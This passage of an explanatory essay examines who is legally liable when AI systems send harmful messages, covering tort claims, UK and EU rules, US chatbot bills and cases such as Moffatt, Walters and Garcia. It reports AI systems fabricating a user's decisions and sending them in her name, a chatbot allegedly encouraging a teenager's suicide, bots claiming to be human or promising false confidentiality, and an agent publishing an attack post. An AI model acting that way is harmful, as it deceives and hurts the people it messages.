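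| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Carelessness that causes serious distress, in one of a few recognised situations | None, only what a reasonable person would have foreseen | User, deployer or developer |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm of a kind the duty covers | None, as above | User, deployer or developer |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement by someone with a duty to take care over it, and a loss from relying on it | The claimant's belief in the statement | Whoever made the statement or had it made for them |
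| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant that reaches a third person | In the US, at least carelessness about the truth by the publisher | Anyone who published it |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that causes injury or damages property | Usually none | The manufacturer, including the maker of a faulty component |

None of these claims depends on the system's state of mind. A message's malicious tone may help show how badly it hurt the claimant, but the claimant still has to connect the message to a person or company.

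English courts once came close to imposing liability for apparent intent alone. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a practical joker told a woman that her husband had broken both legs. The shock made her ill for weeks. The joker had not wanted that, but the judge held that such a statement was so obviously likely to cause harm that the law should treat him as having intended it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this rule in 2015. A claimant must now prove that the defendant actually intended to cause at least severe distress, and that an illness or physical harm followed.

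Dana did not intend to hurt her brother when her assistant told him that he was not welcome at her wedding. An American court could also consider whether the app company was reckless, meaning that it knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. The company may have known that the assistant sometimes invented family decisions. But if it expected only some awkward misunderstandings, it probably did not show the extreme disregard that courts call outrageous.

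### Carelessness and the price of a hurt feeling

In a negligence claim, the brother wouldn't need to prove that anyone meant to hurt him, but the kind of harm he suffered would be an obstacle. English courts do not compensate distress alone in negligence, however severe, unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. Many American states allow a claim for negligently caused distress only if the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative get hurt.

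An old American exception comes close to the brother's case. Some courts allowed people to recover for distress when a telegraph company carelessly told them that a relative had died. The message mattered because of its emotional effect, so the company could easily foresee the harm a mistake would cause. The brother could argue that an app that answers family texts handles the same kind of message. The app's maker would reply that a false report of a death is far worse than a mistaken snub, which a phone call can clear up. The maker would probably win, but a court that wanted to extend the exception could rely on the comparison.

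He would also have to show that the company owed him a duty. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarises an essay on this question by Jane Bambauer, a scholar of free speech law. She expects the answer to depend on how courts see the relationship between an AI system and its reader. If the two are like strangers, courts will probably treat the output like a book or a newspaper, for which negligence claims rarely succeed. If the system acts like a doctor or financial adviser, its provider may owe the same duties as one. Bambauer suggests that courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media. That approach suits Dana's text less well than an answer to a question about mushrooms, because the app wrote the text for one reader and sent it under his sister's name.

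How much the law counts distress also affects what precautions a company has reason to take. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which someone is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose asking Dana for one extra tap would take five cents' worth of her time and prevent a mistake that otherwise happens in 2% of such replies. The company is careless if $L$ is more than $0.05 / 0.02$, or $2.50. Most people would surely pay more than that to avoid an afternoon of believing their sister had disowned them. But if the law values that afternoon at zero, then $P \times L$ is also zero, and the company has no legal reason to add the tap. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows how a company can be morally careless without being liable for negligence.

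### False statements and damaged reputations

Negligent misrepresentation mainly covers financial loss, and the brother lost no money by believing the false text. Even if he had cancelled a flight to the wedding and couldn't get a refund, he would still have to show that somebody owed him a duty to get the statement right. American courts mostly look for such duties in business dealings, and English courts look for someone who took responsibility for the information. Few judges would want to find either in a text about a family wedding.

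Dana's brother could not sue for defamation, because nobody else received the text and it contains no damaging claim about him. Dana would have a stronger case, because the text falsely presents her as having shut her brother out, and he received it. But in England she would have to show serious harm to her reputation, and few people would think much worse of someone for leaving an estranged brother off the guest list. She had also allowed the app to write to him for her.

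### The UK statement on AI harms

English lawyers have set out in detail how these claims would work when nobody chose the words. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs and the Ministry of Justice supports, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, 2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) confirms that this is the final version, after a public consultation on a draft. The statement does not bind any court, though judges are likely to take it into account. The UKJT limited it to harm that nobody caused deliberately.

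The UKJT thinks existing law can deal with most cases. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May gives its conclusions on the questions that matter most here:

- When a system acts autonomously, its developer or deployer could be liable for the harm unless the harm was unforeseeable.
- When a bad actor misuses a system, the developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse.
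- When a chatbot makes a false statement, a person can be liable if they presented the chatbot as communicating for them, or represented that its statements were true.

For false statements, the UKJT recommends looking for carelessness in a chatbot's design, testing and deployment rather than in its output. This resembles the philosophers' tracing argument, in which someone is to blame for an earlier choice. A court using this approach could find the app company careless even though nobody there had seen the brother's question.

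According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UKJT holds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. That makes the app company a more likely defendant than the developer, because it knew its customers would use the model to answer relatives. If several parties had each breached a duty, the brother might not have to prove which breach caused the harm. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not accept that each "materially contributed" to a single harm, as they already do for some industrial diseases.

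Labelling a statement as AI-generated could also change who is responsible for it. In the UKJT's view, someone who passes on information as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. So a note saying that an AI assistant wrote the text would have given Dana a better legal defence.

For defamation, the UKJT considers whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to meet this test if they reviewed the output before it appeared, or if their business deployed the system to publish statements to the public. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh told it to blog often but apparently didn't read the attack before it was published, and there is no sign that the operator was running a business. An English court might still find that telling an agent to blog authorises its posts. But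 treating review as a sign of liability has an awkward result, because it favours people who let their agents publish unread.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

Product liability avoids many of these problems because the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In England it may not cover chatbots, since Slaughter and May think it is probably relevant only when AI is part of a physical product such as a household appliance. By contrast, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers all kinds of software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers.

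Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article from October, still gives the same deadline, so the date does not appear to have changed. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. An assistant that launched in November 2026 would therefore fall outside the new rules, perhaps until its maker changed it substantially.

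Several provisions look as if somebody had written them with Dana's brother in mind:

- Any natural person who suffers the damage can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product.
- A company that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.
- The app company and the developer can both be liable, if the developer's model is a component that made the app defective.
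- A third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability, so the company could not point to Dana's carelessness with her settings.
- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The app company could not prove this just by showing that its own ten tests went well. OpenAI has already written a rule against treating a guess about a user's wishes as a decision, so the app company would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

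The brother would still probably lose, because the directive does not cover an unhappy afternoon. It covers damage to psychological health only if the damage is medically recognised, and its preamble refers to harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. If he had such an injury, he could also claim for the suffering it caused, as far as national law allows. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not count by themselves.

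Even if he became ill, the company could argue that the harm came from information. According to the new directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive that bad advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. A text message also hurts through its meaning. Unlike a newspaper, however, the assistant generates its own text. Its failure to detect that it lacked an answer looks like a fault in how the software behaves, and the new directive plainly covers software that causes damage when it runs. It would be odd to make developers liable for unexpected behaviour but exempt every system whose behaviour consists of producing text.

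Even if the assistant counts as malfunctioning software, it may not be legally defective. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so working badly is not enough. An assistant that sends the wrong start time has failed at its task but is still safe. One that tells relatives they are unwelcome could be unsafe if such messages foreseeably make some people ill, and the brother would need evidence of that.

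In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, mainly to make claims that depend on fault easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The withdrawn proposal would have let each country decide what harm counts, so even reviving it might not help people whose distress falls short of an illness.

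### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, the products most likely to cause emotional harm. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, California defines a companion chatbot broadly, as a system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. New York's definition is narrower and depends on features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings.

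| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is not human | When a reasonable person might think it is | Clearly and at regular intervals |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published prevention protocol | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
| Children | Extra safeguards, including reminders to take a break | No separate set of safeguards |
| Who can enforce the law, as passed | Anyone injured by a violation, who can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state's attorney general, who can seek penalties |

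California's $1,000 minimum for damages gives people a reason to sue over harm that is hard to measure. They must still show an actual injury caused by a breach of one of the law's specific duties. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine and follows its suicide protocol may not breach any of those duties by telling an adult user "You're a failure."

Neither law was written for someone like Dana's brother. The disclosure rule would have helped him a great deal if it had covered him, since he thought a human had written the text. But it protects users of companion chatbots, and he was corresponding with his sister through what is probably a productivity tool.

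Other states may soon have their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children well.

Congress has not settled the matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) reported on 30 November that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. Several proposals were under discussion in 2026:

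- **The GUARD Act** would ban AI companions for minors and make all chatbots disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to Senator Hawley’s office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) notes that it would leave states free to pass their own protections.
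- **The KIDS Act** would require parental controls for chatbots, among many other things. It passed the House by 267 votes to 117 in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes strong opposition from senators who want a stricter duty of care.
- **The SAFE KIDS Act**, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set federal rules on child safety and privacy for chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
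- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state AI laws, which could put California's right to sue at risk. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

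Under the GUARD Act, the company's state of mind would also matter, however deliberate the chatbot's words seemed. The law firm Covington reports that the bill's ban applies to companies that act "knowing or recklessly disregarding" certain facts about their chatbots. The CLAIM Act is the only one of these bills aimed at people in the brother's position, who never chose to deal with the system. But making it easier to sue will not help him unless the law also counts his distress as harm.

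### Why Section 230 fits generated text poorly

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post, even if the claim is otherwise valid. A forum does not count as the publisher of a user's insult, so the target has to sue the user.

The protection covers only information from *another* provider, and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A messaging service that only delivered Dana's text would probably be protected. The app company is in a much weaker position because its own product composed the sentence. If the company were immune too, there might be no author left to sue, whereas when a forum is immune, the person who wrote the post can still be sued.

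A company could reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompt. This argument is less plausible the more a system adds, because the result is harder to call someone else's information. Apple's summary of Nick Spreen's break-up texts stayed fairly close to his girlfriend's meaning, and a tool that corrects spelling changes even less. In Dana's case, the system added the claim that her brother was unwelcome, which nobody had written.

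Bhardwaj, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, accuses companies of describing generated text as the output of a neutral tool in some cases and claiming constitutional protection for it as speech in others. The two arguments are not strictly contradictory, because a lawyer can offer one in case the other fails. But they fit together badly, since Section 230 protects companies only from liability for somebody else's words.

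Defenders of a broad immunity worry that without it, companies would make chatbots refuse any sensitive question. That is a real drawback, but Congress gave forums immunity because no forum can check every post by millions of strangers. A company that generates the text can at least test and change the system that produces it. Even without the immunity, the brother would still have to prove one of the claims above to hold a company liable.

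### Terms that the recipient never accepted

Companies also try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's terms in 2023 placed responsibility for output solely on the user, according to Bhardwaj. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent, ActuIA reports. Character.AI instead warns users that everything its characters say is made up. This notice does not assign responsibility, but it could make it harder for a user to claim that they reasonably relied on a statement.

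The app's terms do not bind Dana's brother, who never agreed to them. Dana could not accept them for him by installing the app, just as a driver cannot sign away a pedestrian's right to sue. The terms may still affect who ends up paying. If he won a claim against the company, it might try to recover the money from Dana under a clause that made her responsible for the output.

Such clauses have limits even when people accept them. Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to an injured person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, makes the same point with a hypothetical carmaker that announces its brakes sometimes fail and asks drivers not to rely on them. The comparison works well for a chatbot that encourages self-harm but less well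 for ordinary mistakes, because users can check a doubtful statement more easily than their brakes on a motorway.

### Should a chatbot count as an employee?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes that if a chatbot gives advice or guidance that would make a human liable, the company that provides the chatbot should be liable. The company could also use the defences available to a human, including free speech. He cites the Air Canada case, in which the airline was held responsible for its chatbot's bad advice about refunds.

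The best argument for this rule is that it prevents companies from escaping liability by replacing staff with software. Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs, but the UKJT concludes that this can't apply to an AI tool, because the tool is not a person and so cannot commit a wrong. A company that replaces its helpline workers with a chatbot could therefore face fewer claims for the same bad advice, unless customers can prove that the company set the chatbot up carelessly.

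An English court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as the business's own. Some organisations also owe duties that they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm that this duty covers, even if using the system was reasonable.

One objection to MacCarthy's rule is that many wrongs require a state of mind, and a chatbot has none to compare with an employee's. If a helpline worker told a caller "Please die", a court could infer that the worker meant to cause distress. To apply the rule to Gemini, a court would have to decide what a human who wrote those words would have intended and attribute that intention to Google. Apparent intent would then substitute for real intent, much as it did in *Wilkinson v Downton*. This may be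 fair when the only consequence is compensation, but it seems unfair to punish a company for malice that nobody there felt. Under a better version of the rule, courts would disregard intention and consider whether a reasonable employee would have sent the message.

If the law treats a chatbot as an employee, it can also be unclear who the employer is. MacCarthy considers a company whose chatbot talks to the public under the company's name. Dana's assistant wrote in her name and for her purposes, so a court might treat it as her secretary. She would then be liable for its mistakes even if she had been careful, while the company that built it and wrote its instructions might pay nothing. To avoid this, the rule would have to assign liability based on who controls the system's behaviour instead of whose name is on the message.

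Scale also makes the comparison with employees harder, because a chatbot that lapses as often as an employee could upset thousands of customers instead of a few. Companies might respond by having their chatbots refuse to discuss grief, relationships or health at all. MacCarthy accepts that companies should either make such answers safe or prevent them, although if they prevent them, people with nobody else to ask would lose a source of answers.

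Even if these objections were answered and the law treated chatbots exactly like employees, Dana's brother would still have no claim. Suppose Dana had employed a human secretary, who carelessly guessed that her brother was not welcome and told him so. The secretary did not mean to hurt him, he did not become ill or lose money, and nobody else read the message. He could not successfully sue the secretary, so neither Dana nor anyone else would be vicariously liable.

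### What would have to be different

Fairly small changes to the story would give someone a realistic claim.

| Change to the story | Claim it could support | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The brother develops depression, which a doctor attributes to the text | Negligence, or product liability in the EU for a newly marketed app | Proving a duty in negligence; in the EU, whether the text is "information" |
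| The assistant tells the family group chat that he stole from their mother | Defamation | Showing who published or authorised the message |
| The company had designed the assistant to start quarrels because they kept people texting | Intentional infliction of distress in the US | Proving that the company knew how severe the distress could be |
| A venue's chatbot wrongly tells him that his booking is cancelled, and he pays for another room | Negligent misrepresentation | Showing that he reasonably relied on it |

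The amount a person can claim does not always match how badly he was hurt. A wasted hotel booking might bother him much less than a hurtful text from his sister, but he can prove what the booking cost with a receipt.

A regulator might be able to act where the brother cannot. Baker McKenzie warns that companies must not mislead consumers about how much of an interaction is human, and officials enforcing such rules do not have to find a person with a diagnosable illness. They can consider the app's two thousand mistaken texts together, whereas a court hearing the brother's claim would consider only his. A fine would give the company a reason to add the extra tap, but the money would normally go to the state, and the brother would still have no explanation of what happened.

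## What courts and regulators have decided so far

Judges have applied these rules to only a few AI-generated messages. The three main rulings come from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a state court in Georgia and a federal trial court in Florida, and none binds courts elsewhere. The other disputes have produced only complaints, which give one side's version of events, and settlements, reached without a court deciding who was right.

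| Dispute | The message | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice about a refund | Ruling against the airline, 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A false accusation of embezzlement | Ruling for OpenAI, 2025 |
| noyb's complaint against OpenAI | A false claim that a father had killed his children | Complaint to a regulator, 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Months of chats before a teenager's death | Preliminary ruling, 2025; settlement, 2026 |
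| Raine v. OpenAI | Months of chats before a teenager's death | The parents' allegations and OpenAI's defence, 2025 |
| Eight US states v. OpenAI | Medical advice, encouragement of self-harm and violence | Complaints, October 2026 |

### A refund for a grieving passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, passengers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

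In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he thought it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

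Rivers found Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He did not consider whether the chatbot had any intent or knowledge, because the decision did not depend on it.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker support for rules about AI than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released, so it may have displayed a scripted answer. The airline also relied on contract terms without submitting them to the tribunal. A company that provided better evidence might have had a more favorable result.

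Moffatt received interest, fees and $650.88 in damages, which was the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. Moffatt did not ask for compensation for being misled on the day of a death in the family, and received none.

### An accusation its reader did not believe

Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling a gun-rights foundation's money. ChatGPT made the statement when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that it was untrue and, according to the ABA Journal, never published it.

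The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes the decision at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The judge first held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that defamation under Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. In this case, that depended on what Riehl knew about ChatGPT. He had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

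Walters had argued that disclaimers should not be enough to avoid liability. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway. The comparison has some force, since gossip can ruin people even when everyone knows the source is unreliable, but it fits badly when the reader checked the story and rejected it. Dana's brother, unlike that reader, saw no warning.

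The judge also found no evidence of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, but he had not tried to do so.

This may not help the company behind Dana's assistant, which also knew that its product made mistakes, because the brother could point to a specific precaution, the extra tap before the assistant answers a sensitive question. Walters also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will usually meet it.

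Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance for stronger ones.

In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The complaint relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway and requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It therefore does not depend on whether anyone believed the story. The group argues that a disclaimer cannot make up for false data, and it asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the output.

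If a regulator accepted that argument, Holmen would not need to prove carelessness, financial loss or that a reader believed the error, a much more generous standard than the Georgia ruling's. But the complaint is only noyb's interpretation of the law, and a model that draws each word at random may never be accurate about everyone. OpenAI responded that the error came from a version of ChatGPT that predated its web search feature.

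### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after his last exchange with that chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

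In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of Garcia's claims could go ahead. At this stage, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the order does not establish what caused Sewell's death.

| Claim | Could it go ahead? | Conway's main reason |
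|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | No | No outrageous conduct, and none aimed at Garcia herself |
| Product liability | In part | The app was a product as far as its design was concerned, but its ideas were not |
| Negligence | Yes | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Yes | Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell using the app had she known the dangers |
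| Deceptive trade practices | Yes | Many characters insisted that they were real people |
| Liability of Google | Yes | Google allegedly helped to build the system and knew of its dangers |

Conway dismissed the distress claim for two reasons. In Florida, she wrote, outrageous conduct "typically requires offensive physical contact", and all of Sewell's interactions took place through a phone or another device. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother, Garcia, was not present. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wishes Conway had explained the first reason more fully and questions why she separated mother and son when Garcia was suing for his estate as well as for herself.

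The first reason has wider consequences because no text message involves physical contact. If other Florida judges apply it strictly, even people who deliberately write cruel messages will rarely be liable for the distress they cause, and companies whose software writes such messages will be even less likely to be liable.

### From the message to the design

American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. One court dismissed a woman's product liability claim against the maker of a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when someone claimed its design had distracted the driver who hit them. Judge Conway had to decide whether Character.AI was more like the video game or Lyft.

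Conway decided that it resembled both. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as "Uhm" and a display that made characters appear to be typing. Conway allowed the product claims only where they arose from the design.

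This meant Garcia did not have to establish what the chatbot intended in its last exchange with Sewell, which may be impossible. Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and the chatbot urged him to do so. That would be an ordinary line in a romance, but a boy thinking about suicide could take it as encouragement. No person wrote the message, so nobody can explain which meaning was intended. Garcia could instead ask why a 14-year-old could have such conversations for months, and why the characters denied being machines. People at the company made those decisions, and a court can question them and read their emails.

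Apparent intent was still relevant to the case. According to Garcia, Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to generated text, because people naturally assume that someone is behind the words. She alleged that Sewell did this and that the app's humanlike design was the defect that caused it. Conway accepted that this could support a claim.

So a company can be at fault for making a machine seem to mean what it writes. In some of Joo's experiments, giving an AI a name and hobbies reduced the company's share of the blame, but under Garcia's theory those same details would be evidence against the company.

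Goldman rejects the distinction as "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also regards design choices as part of a company's own expression. His objection is strongest for the human mannerisms, because a sentence like "I missed you" has a meaning, and the app's tendency to write such sentences is part of its design.

It may still be possible to draw a workable line between a single message and a pattern. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes were common on some of the companion apps they tested and absent from another. Describing that difference doesn't require deciding what any particular reply meant. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, similarly reads the order as concerning the chatbot's architecture and operation rather than its individual messages.

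Under this approach, "You are not welcome" would count as an idea, and Dana's brother could not base a product claim on it. He could complain that the app answered questions only Dana could decide, sent the answers without showing her, and gave no sign that a machine had written them. He would still need to show an injury that the law compensates.

### What Google had to do with it

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia argued that it had supplied a part of the product. Conway held that this argument would fail if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google later provided Character Technologies with computing services tailored to its needs.

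Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm. The employees' warnings mattered most to this claim, which requires actual knowledge of wrongdoing. Goldman observes that Google might later have shown that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the problem.

He also worries that any developer who lets others build on its model could become liable for whatever they do with it. The allegations against Google were narrower, since they involved much more than selling access to a finished model. The developer behind Dana's assistant might have no such involvement, but it could still be liable for a defect in the model itself.

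### Are generated words speech?

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Its motion to dismiss, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), compares the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a "mountain" of precedent for this argument, including cases in which a minor had died by suicide.

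The company relied on its users' right to receive speech instead of claiming to be the speaker. Conway agreed that it could defend its users' rights, much as courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway reasoned that speech expresses something, and she drew on an opinion about social media by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett suggested that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a certain view, but perhaps not when it tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and lets the AI decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

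Goldman considers this plainly wrong, arguing that words strung together are speech and that the only open question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free speech advocacy group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory".

If the right to free speech belongs to readers, it is not obvious why they should lose it when nobody intended the words. A government that banned chatbots from explaining its critics' arguments would be censoring what people can read, even though no human wrote the explanations. But this does not establish everything the company needs to show. Courts regularly hold people liable for defamatory or fraudulent speech, and the design claims mostly concerned matters such as age checks.

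In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Goldman had argued before the ruling that the government cannot require online age checks, so lacking them cannot make an app defective. His claim is now too broad, but the ruling concerned sexual material and does not settle whether the government can require age checks for chatbots.

The free speech argument is also hard to reconcile with the usual excuse for a hurtful message, that nobody meant it. Under Conway's reasoning, a company that convincingly denies that any person chose the words weakens its claim that they were somebody's expression.

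### A settlement and a bankruptcy

In January 2026, before a jury had heard the case, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose (The Washington Times, 2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. In February, an Orlando law firm was still asking for a share of the settlement money, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

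Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property.

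Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August it was losing $8 to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January, so it might have failed even without any lawsuits.

Character.ai's bankruptcy affects anyone with a claim against it, because a US bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and injured people have to share what is left with its other creditors. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported on 3 December that a buyer had been chosen, with a court hearing still to come. The $24.7 million price is roughly what the company was losing every three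 months. Making the deployer liable does little for a victim if the deployer has no money, which is one reason to also sue a larger company such as Google.

The sale has also produced a dispute about a misleading message. During a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI "therapist" wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the message from a court notice by state attorneys general and notes that users' private conversations are among the assets for sale. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of user data.

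Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can make a promise, but the states do not need an answer to ask the court to make the company or its buyer protect the data. Such an order would help users more than an expression of regret from the chatbot.

### OpenAI's claim of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market.

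In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of the product. Its terms prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. Both OpenAI's account and his parents' are claims by parties to the lawsuit.

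The misuse defence makes sense when someone uses a product in a way its maker could not reasonably expect. A chair maker is not responsible if a customer burns the chair to keep warm, but should expect people to stand on it. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is much closer to the second case. OpenAI's rules against under-age use and self-harm suggest that it had foreseen both.

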